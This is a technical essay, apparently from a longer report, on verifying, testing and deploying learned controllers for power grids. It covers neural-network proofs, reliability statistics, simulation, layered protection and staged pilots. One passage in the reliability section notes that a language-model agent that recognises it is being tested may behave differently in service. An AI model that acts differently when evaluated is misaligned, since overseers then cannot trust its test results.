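The 14-bus network's test accuracy of 99.8% was not very informative, because a rule that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 99.0%. The verifier searched for misclassified points close to correctly classified ones. In one case, lowering four generators' outputs by 0.5% of their range made the network classify a safe point as unsafe. This was only a false alarm, but it showed that the network's boundary between safe and unsafe points was in the wrong place. On a 9-bus grid, the researchers added 1,152 errors of this kind to the training data and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points for which the verifier could find a misclassified point within 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

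The largest grid had 162 buses, and its network had four layers of 100 units. The verifier returned no answer in 50 minutes. The researchers then set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the rest. The same query then took 22 seconds, and the network was still 99.7% accurate. Engineers who intend to verify a controller should plan for this before they train it.

These proofs establish what the network will output, and that output may be wrong. Around the point of lowest generation and load on the 9-bus grid, the verifier proved that one network would output "safe" as long as no input rose above 32.7% of its range, but the region that was actually safe ended at 31.7%.

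Later work examined neural networks that predict the optimal power flow, the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues calculated the worst violation such a network could cause anywhere in its input range, on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst violation conventional methods had found. It occurred at the edges of the training range, and the researchers reduced it by training on a wider range than the network would be used for. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also reduced the worst violations, by building the grid's equations into the training.

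The 2026 competition included nine networks that predict optimal power flow using the full equations for alternating current. They have up to 402 inputs and 680,000 weights. The tools had to determine whether violations of power balance and of line, generator and voltage limits stay within a tolerance when demand varies around a known pattern. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, proving the property in 62 and finding counterexamples in six.

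The high number of proofs shows that verifiers can now handle the sines and cosines in these equations. It isn't evidence that the networks are good, because the test's designers chose the tolerances so that a simple search would find no violation. All of these networks judge or propose a single operating point, and none of the proofs covers a controller that acts on a grid every few seconds.

### What remains out of reach for large models

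Large language models have billions of weights, far more than any of these networks. The most similar models in the competition are two image models that also use the transformer design. Their designers shrank them to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights to make verification feasible, but the winning tool still left 77 of the 200 problems undecided.

Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to state the property they want to prove. As with the gates for language-model agents, there is often no precise condition to check, for instance in a plan to restore power after a storm. Zheng and colleagues therefore regard verifying unrestricted general-purpose models as a long-term challenge, and think it should not be a condition for using them.

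One set of competition problems shows what can currently be proved about systems that process language. A language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The tools verify only the small network. Each property covers a box drawn around the lists for various rewordings of one sentence. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

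Zheng and colleagues recommend proving properties of the parts around the large model, such as the checks on its output and the steps that translate that output into a form other software can use. The translation needs attention because later reasoning can be formally correct but based on false information. If an agent misreads a log and reports an open breaker as closed, power-flow software will accurately calculate the flows for the wrong network.

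They also suggest that a language model write programs or specifications for an independent tool to check. A model could draft the voltage rule, for instance, and a verifier could prove that the rule keeps the voltage in its band. The rule would then run without the model.

### The assumptions behind a proof

The usual objection to these proofs is that they are about a model, not the plant itself. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) shows that the real system has a property if the model has it and every assumption linking the model to the real system holds. If any of those assumptions fails, the proof remains mathematically valid but no longer supports a claim about the equipment.

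Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on systems that join software to physical equipment. More than half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned modelling, such as whether the equations describe the plant accurately. Only 8.5% concerned sensors or the software that interprets them, even though many of the guarantees depend on good measurements. Assumptions about the neural networks were rarer still. Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states. The researchers note that page limits may explain some omissions, and that their findings may not apply to engineering practice.

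For the second small controller, an engineer can list the assumptions and calculate how wrong each could be, with the others unchanged, before the voltage could leave the band.

| Assumption | Value in the proof | Proof still works for | How to check it in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a full command | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.073 | Compare the voltage before and after each command |
| Largest disturbance | 0.002 | Up to 0.02 | Record changes that the command doesn't explain |
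| Largest meter error | 0 | Up to 0.0475 | Compare with a second meter |
| Starting voltage | 0.95 to 1.05 | The same range | Read both meters before switching on |
| Equipment can respond | Always | No exceptions | Track the remaining taps and reactors |

The margins are generous because the controller is simple and its corrections are much larger than the disturbance, but they don't cover every fault. If the meter sticks at 0.98, the controller keeps raising the voltage, which passes the upper limit in three or four steps if it starts at 1.00. By then the meter error is larger than the table allows.

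Distribution shift affects this kind of proof less than it affects test results. A proof for every voltage in the band doesn't depend on how often each voltage occurs, so it still holds in a summer with many more readings near 1.04. The proof no longer applies if the shift takes the system outside the stated range or changes how the equipment responds, as would happen if new solar farms raised the largest disturbance to 0.03. A guarantee based on sampled data is easier to invalidate, because it usually assumes that conditions in service follow the same pattern as the data.

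The objection is correct, but it is a poor reason to skip the proof. A proof rules out one class of error, bad commands from the network within the stated range, and the work on optimal power flow shows how badly ordinary searches can underestimate such errors. That leaves a list of physical quantities that engineers can measure, but the benefit is lost unless someone writes down the list and monitors those quantities.

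The objection also applies to a runtime gate, since it relies on much the same plant model as the proof. The gate and the proof are still useful together. At every reading from 0.945 to 1.055, the barrier gate described earlier would pass the second controller's command unchanged. If the gate alters a command at such a reading, either the installed network is not the one the engineers verified, or the gate and the controller are receiving different readings. The utility should investigate the first time this happens.

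## Measuring reliability where proof runs out

A proof about a learned controller doesn't show how often the proof's assumptions fail, and for a large neural network there may be no proof. Engineers then run the complete system, count its failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. This works well for moderate reliability, but a single system would have to run for thousands of years to demonstrate the highest levels in safety standards.

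### Safety integrity levels

Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a function is in continuous mode if it runs as part of normal operation, as voltage control does. Its level then limits its average number of dangerous failures per hour. The last column shows how long one unit would have to run without failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the upper limit.

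| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Some functions, such as the shut-off valve that stops a water tank overflowing, act less than once a year. For these, the standard requires the chance of failure each time they are needed to be below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at level 4. Some industries exclude level 4 as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

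A level also determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the equipment. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that the standard recommends development methods but doesn't require developers to demonstrate that their software meets the failure rate. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) calls it "astonishing" that users of the standard still didn't agree on what reliability these methods deliver. A product's level may therefore reflect how engineers built it rather than how often it fails.

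### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If a system with a constant failure rate runs for time T without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/T. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run this long would occur less than one time in twenty. The 99% limit is about 4.6/T. A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/T.

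In early 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column for 840 hours at a Japanese chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials, according to Yokogawa (2022), which developed the controller. A failure-free trial of that length supports an upper limit of 3/840, or about 3.6 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, which is one failure every 12 days. Four years of continuous running without failure, about 35,000 hours, would lower the limit to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure every 16 months. That is still almost nine times the maximum rate for level 1.

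The controller may be far more reliable than these limits. Nobody offered it as a safety function, and the plant kept its existing interlocks. It has not run continuously since the trial, so its operating record is shorter than the time elapsed. A reliability claim needs a definition of failure and a complete count of failures, but Yokogawa's statement that "basically, no human intervention was required" leaves it unclear whether operators ever stepped in.

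The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. The trial ran from 17 January to 21 February, so it included winter weather but no summer heat. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and the test to detect every failure. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a level 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, three times what the table requires. They still doubt that these logs justify that use, because the system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since it started, and such a long sequence rarely repeats.

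The reliability of a frozen controller that uses only its present readings is easier to measure because each decision is a separate trial, but the network around the controller still changes. A language-model agent that recognises a test may behave differently in service. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

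Error rates that sound low can also be too high for a controller that acts often. The hypothetical voltage controller makes about 3.2 million decisions a year, so one error per million decisions means about three errors a year. That is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 36 times the upper limit for level 1 if every error is dangerous. To meet the limit, the controller could make at most one dangerous error per 36 million decisions. The neural network that judged the security of a 14-bus grid was 99.8% accurate in testing. At the controller's pace, it would make about 6,300 errors a year.

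### Why testing alone falls short

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years.

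Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

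t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that a system with 840 clean hours will last another 840. After four clean years, the chance of a fifth is 80%. To be 99% sure of one more year, the observer would need to see 99 clean years first.

Debugging tends to bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system, twelve times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network may change all of its weights, so the new version's count of failure-free hours should restart from zero.

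These arguments are convincing for the highest levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 and recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by testing. But the arguments don't rule out measuring more modest reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed ceilings that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing its owner can afford.

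### More units and prior evidence

Level 1 requires 34 years of failure-free running, which several identical controllers can accumulate together. Suppose the utility installs the same frozen controller in forty districts. Together they run 350,400 hours in a year, and if none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just inside level 1. The same forty controllers would have to run without failure for almost nine years to reach level 2 and about 860 years to reach level 4.

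However, the forty records are not independent. If all the districts have the same mild summer, their records test the system under only one summer's conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), additional failure-free runs can even reduce a cautious assessor's confidence if the other evidence is weak. A very long failure-free record may then be easier to explain by outcomes that tend to repeat than by a reliable system.

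This evidence also has to come from units in service, so customers bear the risk while it accumulates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests keeping the early claims small. An airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before approval, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already flown more than 62 million times. At the start, regulators need only enough confidence in a small fleet for about six months, rather than a prediction covering all of those flights. That fleet's record can then support a larger fleet for the next six months.

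Evidence from before the test can also reduce the hours of testing needed. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior. The assessor states the beliefs that the evidence supports and then finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

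Suppose the invented controller's engineers want to show that it has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. From their proofs and their experience with similar controllers, they are 80% confident that the true rate is at most 10⁻⁶. The least favourable prior puts this 80% exactly at 10⁻⁶ and the other 20% just above 10⁻⁵. After T hours without failure, their confidence in the claim is at least

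0.8e^(−0.000001T) / (0.8e^(−0.000001T) + 0.2e^(−0.00001T))

This reaches 95% after about 173,000 hours, compared with 300,000 using the 3/T rule. The table shows the effect of other starting points.

| Initial confidence in 10⁻⁶ or better | Failure-free hours to reach 95% | Years for one controller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 37 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 9.5 |
| 94% | 21,000 | 2.4 |

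In the last row, more than two years of testing raises the engineers' confidence by one percentage point. Almost all of their confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so a sceptical regulator should examine that evidence first. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection in 1993, arguing that a short test can support a very strong claim only if the assessor nearly believed the claim already.

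This method has been applied mainly to self-driving cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed it because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how demanding the method is when failures do occur. For a fleet with 43 fatalities, under the paper's assumptions, this conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other statistical methods to support the same claim.

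Past operation is weaker evidence of reliability after conditions change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 80% initial confidence and 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions together support 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this only to about 90%, and it then levels off because more old data can't remove the doubt about whether the new conditions are harder.

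The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. Logs that count failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A safe stop also doesn't prove that braking was necessary, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. A utility with a runtime gate has the same problem, so it should record every original command that the gate changes and simulate what that command would have done.

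### Testing in simulation

Butler and Finelli made one exception to their argument, for systems that act rarely and whose actions engineers can test quickly. Engineers can simulate many years of such a system's operation in a short time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to test for the flight computer's reliability target is over a million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but 1.3 years for one that acts once a day. They set these systems aside because most real-time systems act far more often.

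The hypothetical voltage controller acts only every 10 seconds, and computers are much faster now. Suppose one computer can simulate 10,000 decisions a second, including the network's response. It could then simulate the 300,000 hours of operation needed for level 1 in three hours, and the 34,000 years needed for level 4 in 125 days. Checking the results is easy, because the program only has to test whether the voltage stayed within the band.

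Rare-event simulation is faster still. Importance sampling, one common method, makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects the result. Suppose a large solar farm drops out suddenly in one of every million control cycles, and the controller mishandles one in 100 of these dropouts. Ordinary simulation would produce about one failure per 100 million cycles. If engineers make the solar farm drop out in half of the simulated cycles, they see a failure about once in 200 cycles. Dropouts are now 500,000 times too frequent, so the engineers divide the observed failure rate by 500,000 and get the correct rate of one in 100 million cycles, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within level 1.

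The answer depends on the assumed frequency of the event. If the solar farm actually drops out ten times as often, the failure rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is outside level 1, even though every simulated run was correct. The method also can't find a hazard that the simulator leaves out. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the main doubt was now whether the test software and the way it checked each result could be trusted. If engineers are only 90% confident that their simulator includes everything that matters, a cautious assessor can't be more than 90% confident in the real controller from simulation alone, however long it runs.

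Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested how much an inaccurate simulator matters. The team, some of whom worked for the grid operator ISO New England, trained voltage controllers on grid models with wrong values for impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current. They changed either one line's impedance by 20% or every line's at random by up to 20% either way, then tested the controllers on the correct models. On an artificial 200-bus grid, the controllers still performed almost as well as possible and usually corrected the voltages in one action. The errors had more effect on how well the controllers reduced power losses.

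The researchers also tested changes in the grid's layout. They used ISO New England's grid model, simplified to about 1,200 buses, and trained a controller on 20 selected cases in which one or two pieces of equipment were out of service. They then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected every voltage violation in one action.

By the rule for zero failures, 5,000 clean scenarios put the failure rate below 0.06%, but only for scenarios like those tested. The scenarios included only ten different outages, which the researchers chose for variety and difficulty. If they had chosen the outages at random, a controller that fails on 26% of outages would still have about a 5% chance of handling all ten. Because the choice wasn't random, this calculation is only a rough guide.

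Shi and colleagues conclude that such controllers are suitable for real grids, but they tested them only in simulation. They tested the effect of wrong impedances only on the two smaller grids, not on the New England model. A wrong impedance is also a mild error, because the equations are still right. A simulator that omits communication delays or stuck transformer taps could lead to much worse control. Malik's simulations of line switching showed that learned controllers don't always handle outages this well.

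### Relying on independent layers

A utility can also make do with a less reliable learned controller if it adds other layers of protection. If a company doesn't treat a control system as safety-related, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, doesn't let it claim a failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour for that system. A separate protection system has to provide the rest of the safety.

Suppose the invented controller issues a dangerous command no more than once in 10,000 hours. The runtime gate misses at most one dangerous command in 100, and the interlock fails to act on at most one in 100 of those that the gate misses. If the layers fail independently, the rate at which a dangerous command gets past them all is at most

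10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This equals the upper limit for level 4, and each part is practical to test. The controller needs 30,000 failure-free hours, or about a month of operation across forty districts. The gate and the interlock each need about 300 failure-free tests, according to Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for 95% confidence. Confidence in all three limits together may be only 85%, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

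The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently. Suppose one in 100 of the controller's dangerous commands results from a stuck voltage meter, and the gate and the interlock read the same meter. All three layers would then fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the calculated figure. This would happen even if the gate and the interlock had each passed thousands of tests with a working meter.

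Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independence either. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

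Storms could have this effect on a power grid. Suppose two protective layers each fail in half of the situations during severe storms and never at other times. If storms account for 2% of all situations, each layer fails one time in 100. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail together one time in 10,000. But because they fail only during storms, they fail together one time in 200, assuming that within storms one layer's failure doesn't make the other's more or less likely. An engineer who measured each layer's failure rate correctly and multiplied the two would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 50.

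Operation without failures can't establish that redundant programs fail independently at this level of reliability. Butler and Finelli consider redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers would probably not see a joint failure in a hundred years of observation.

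The case for independence must therefore rest mainly on the design. HSE recommends looking for shared sensors, power supplies, software, locations and maintenance staff, and using different technologies for different layers. It typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. An operator who relies on the same meter as the controller may do much worse, as FirstEnergy's staff did in 2003 when their alarms froze.

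Engineers can also test for shared weaknesses by deliberately causing faults. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software didn't depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon malfunctioned. A utility can run similar tests on a bench by freezing the voltage meter's reading, cutting a power supply or delaying the communications link, and recording which layers fail at the same time.

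## Putting the controller into service and managing changes

Utilities and plant owners usually give a learned controller authority in stages, because even one that has passed its proofs and simulations has never moved real equipment. Before each stage, they need to decide what evidence would justify advancing the controller to the next stage and what would justify returning it to an earlier one. If they wait until something goes wrong, the money already spent becomes a reason to continue.

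| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to advance | Signal to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller acts on a model of the network | It stays within limits in normal conditions and listed faults, and clearly beats the existing control | Engineers can't explain an action, or the gain vanishes when they alter the model slightly |
| Hardware in the loop | Real devices exchange signals with a simulated network | It meets its deadlines when messages arrive late, and the fallback takes over when they don't arrive | A device or link behaves in a way the simulation left out |
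| Advice only | The controller reads live data, but people or the existing control act | Its advice holds up in varied conditions, and engineers can explain the disagreements | Experienced operators reject advice for reasons the engineers can't answer |
| Limited closed loop | The controller acts within tight limits, in one place or at staffed hours | It works through all seasons with few gate interventions, and the stop command works | A limit is broken, or an operator has to take over |
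| Routine closed loop | The controller acts as part of normal operation | Regular reviews confirm that it is still safe and useful | Monitoring finds drift, or the equipment changes |

### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The fullest public account of these stages comes from ENEOS Materials, the Japanese company whose 840-hour trial showed how little a short record can prove. Its Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from similar substances in a distillation column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, partly because rain or snow could change the temperature suddenly. The company kept conventional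 control on the loops where it already worked well.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. According to Yokogawa, which developed the controller, they then tested it on past operating data, including how it responded to problems, and on live data. They checked whether control was stable, the product met its specification and veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. When an action was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained the controller again.

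For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. If the recommendations came as often as the old manual adjustments, operators reviewed about 17,500, five times as many as the trial that followed would have produced.

That trial ran in closed loop for 35 days in January and February 2022. Fixed rules limited the controller's commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a 2026 conference that operators never took over manually and that no product fell outside specification. His account is clearer than the vendor's earlier statement that "basically" nobody had to intervene.

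The operators were less comfortable than this result suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa doesn't report what they were told. If they were told to leave it running, that advice partly explains why they never took over. A utility should tell operators before a trial that they may use the off switch without asking.

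The controller has been in routine use for more than four years. In the first year, it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material, and it used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), that saving is measured against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use.

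All these figures come from the plant's owner and the vendor, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The main result is plausible, because a company can easily meter its steam and would soon notice bad product. Outsiders can't check how the companies calculated the baseline or how many minor faults they left out. Owners also rarely publicise trials they abandon, so readers can't tell from one success how often such projects fail.

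The four years cover more than one version of the controller. Yokogawa reports that a new version with "even higher stability" began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The 35-day trial therefore tested a different version from the one that ran for the following year. Yet in its 2023 announcement, the company listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. The two statements are consistent if the old model would still have worked but the engineers chose to improve it, or if the statements refer to different shutdowns. Neither account describes the tests the new version had to pass.

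### Shadow mode for faster controllers

ENEOS could have operators screen the controller's adjustments because the column needed one only every 15 minutes. The hypothetical voltage controller acts too often for that. Its owner can instead run it in shadow mode, in which it receives live readings and records its commands while the handwritten rule runs the network.

Shadow mode tests the controller on real data at no risk, but it can miss errors that build up. Suppose the learned controller wrongly commands +0.2 whenever the voltage is near or above 1.00. Each command looks harmless in the log, because it would raise the voltage by only 0.004 and the network never carries it out. In closed loop, the network carries out every command, and without disturbances the voltage rises from 1.00 to 1.032 in eight steps. Engineers can find such errors in simulation if the simulator is accurate, but otherwise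 they will first see them when the controller acts.

The utility can make that first experience safer by setting the runtime gate to a narrower voltage band than the actual limits. If the gate's band in one district is 0.97 to 1.03, a voltage of 1.032 fails the trial but is still well below the limit that matters to customers. The utility can widen the band and add districts once the controller has run through a summer and a winter.

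### Sandia's voltage controller in Texas

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has tested a controller that does a similar job to the invented one. *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes software that coordinates inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Utilities usually correct voltage with mechanical equipment that switches on and off. Inverters can adjust it more smoothly, and many are already installed.

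After running computer simulations, the team connected commercial inverters and battery hardware to a simulated grid running in real time. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, explains that simulations don't capture communication problems. With real hardware, the team could see whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

The team then tested the system in Lubbock, Texas, at a wind-energy research facility and on a university microgrid (a small local grid), which includes a data centre. To measure the effect, they ran the system for one full day with the controller and one without it. Darbali-Zamora says the improvement is visible in the voltage graphs, but Sandia gives no figure for it.

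Comparing one day with the controller to one day without it can reveal a large effect. Voltage at the site usually runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. If the voltage is high on almost every ordinary day, a much lower voltage on the day the controller runs is unlikely to be due to chance. Two days are not enough to show a smaller effect, because they may differ in sunshine, wind and demand, and even a controller that did nothing would look better than no controller about half the time.

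Testing more pairs of days would give much stronger evidence. Suppose a utility tests five pairs and tosses a coin to decide which day in each pair has the controller on. A controller with no effect would come out ahead in all five only one time in 32. Showing that failures are rare takes far more running time. By the 3/T rule, one day without a failure supports an upper limit of 3/24 failures per hour, or one every eight hours.

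### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's medical regulators have published more exact conditions for each stage than ENEOS or Sandia have. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. The AI can choose only from approved creams and similar skin products.

According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes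 daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. To advance, the AI needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The conditions for returning to full human review are equally definite. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then loses its authority to act alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. A utility could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

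If 500 cases contained no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be

3/500 = 0.006, or 0.6%

This could still mean six wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, which patients can stop using. The hypothetical voltage controller makes 500 decisions in 83 minutes, so the same error rate, 0.6%, would mean about 52 wrong commands a day.

The pilot's rules would let the AI advance even with five disagreements in the first 100 cases, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Checking a sample of prescriptions afterwards would find few of the remaining errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and six were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time. Reports of side effects would reveal some errors, but probably not a cream that didn't work.

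An agreement rate also depends on how people count agreement. Doctronic's older Utah pilot only renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the recommendations had been judged appropriate by at least one doctor. With a 95% threshold, the AI would fail by the first measure but pass by the second. The State of Utah also notes that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so part of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors. A utility that compares a controller's advice with its operators' choices should therefore define agreement before the trial starts.

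The American College of Physicians (2026) objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that such a system is safe to work independently. It wants evaluations to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. The objection is strong because an AI could agree with doctors on 98% of routine cases and fail on most of the dangerous ones. Voltage control has the same problem, since most of the data come from calm afternoons, which are the least useful for deciding whether a controller is safe to work independently.

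Utah has corrected one weakness of this kind. Doctronic's original agreement let the pilot advance after 250 renewals in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on the list. The revised agreement requires 250 renewals within each group of medications before that group can advance. A utility could similarly count storms, equipment outages and ordinary days separately, so that the controller isn't given authority to act in a storm because it performed well during a long calm spell.

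In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, which is some evidence that the state does not move these systems to a later phase just because time has passed.

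### Learning in service and frozen releases

Once a controller is in service, its owner can let it keep learning from live data or freeze it and replace it only with tested new versions. Continued learning lets it adapt quickly. Suppose a new power line reduces the effect of a full command in the invented network from 0.02 to 0.015. A learning controller might adjust within days, while a frozen one would issue slightly weak commands until the next release.

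Once a controller is updated, old test results no longer describe the version in service. If the controller in the earlier example of nightly retraining ran in forty districts, each version would accumulate at most 960 hours of operation, compared with 350,400 hours a year for a frozen one. Any proof about the old weights would also stop applying each night, and engineers investigating an accident would first have to recover the exact version that was running.

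The controller can also learn the wrong thing. If a meter gradually starts to read low, training on live data will teach the controller to push the voltage up. If the voltage stays near 1.00 for months, training on those readings could change what the network does at 0.955 without anyone noticing.

Practitioners on the conference panel that Khuhro describes favoured controlled updates to control-room models, guided by operators' feedback. They considered reproducibility and validation too important to retrain the models continuously on the live grid. They were discussing systems that mostly advise people. The argument is stronger for a closed-loop controller, because no one reviews its commands before they take effect.

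A utility can get some of the benefit of learning by letting only one number adapt, within limits. The small controller that engineers proved safe earlier commands 40x, where x is the shortfall below nominal voltage, up to a full push of 1 either way. With an effect of 0.02 per full command, this corrects 0.02 × 40 = 80% of the shortfall in each step. An adaptive version would estimate the effect from recent commands, call the estimate b, and command

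u = 0.8x / b

again limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose engineers restrict b to between 0.015 and 0.025, and the true effect also lies in that range. In the worst cases, a command below full strength corrects 0.8 × 0.015/0.025 = 48% of the shortfall or 0.8 × 0.025/0.015 = 133% of it. Both bring the voltage closer to nominal, apart from the disturbance, and a full push from further out also keeps it in the band. The engineers can prove this once for every permitted value of b, and the proof survives while the estimate changes.

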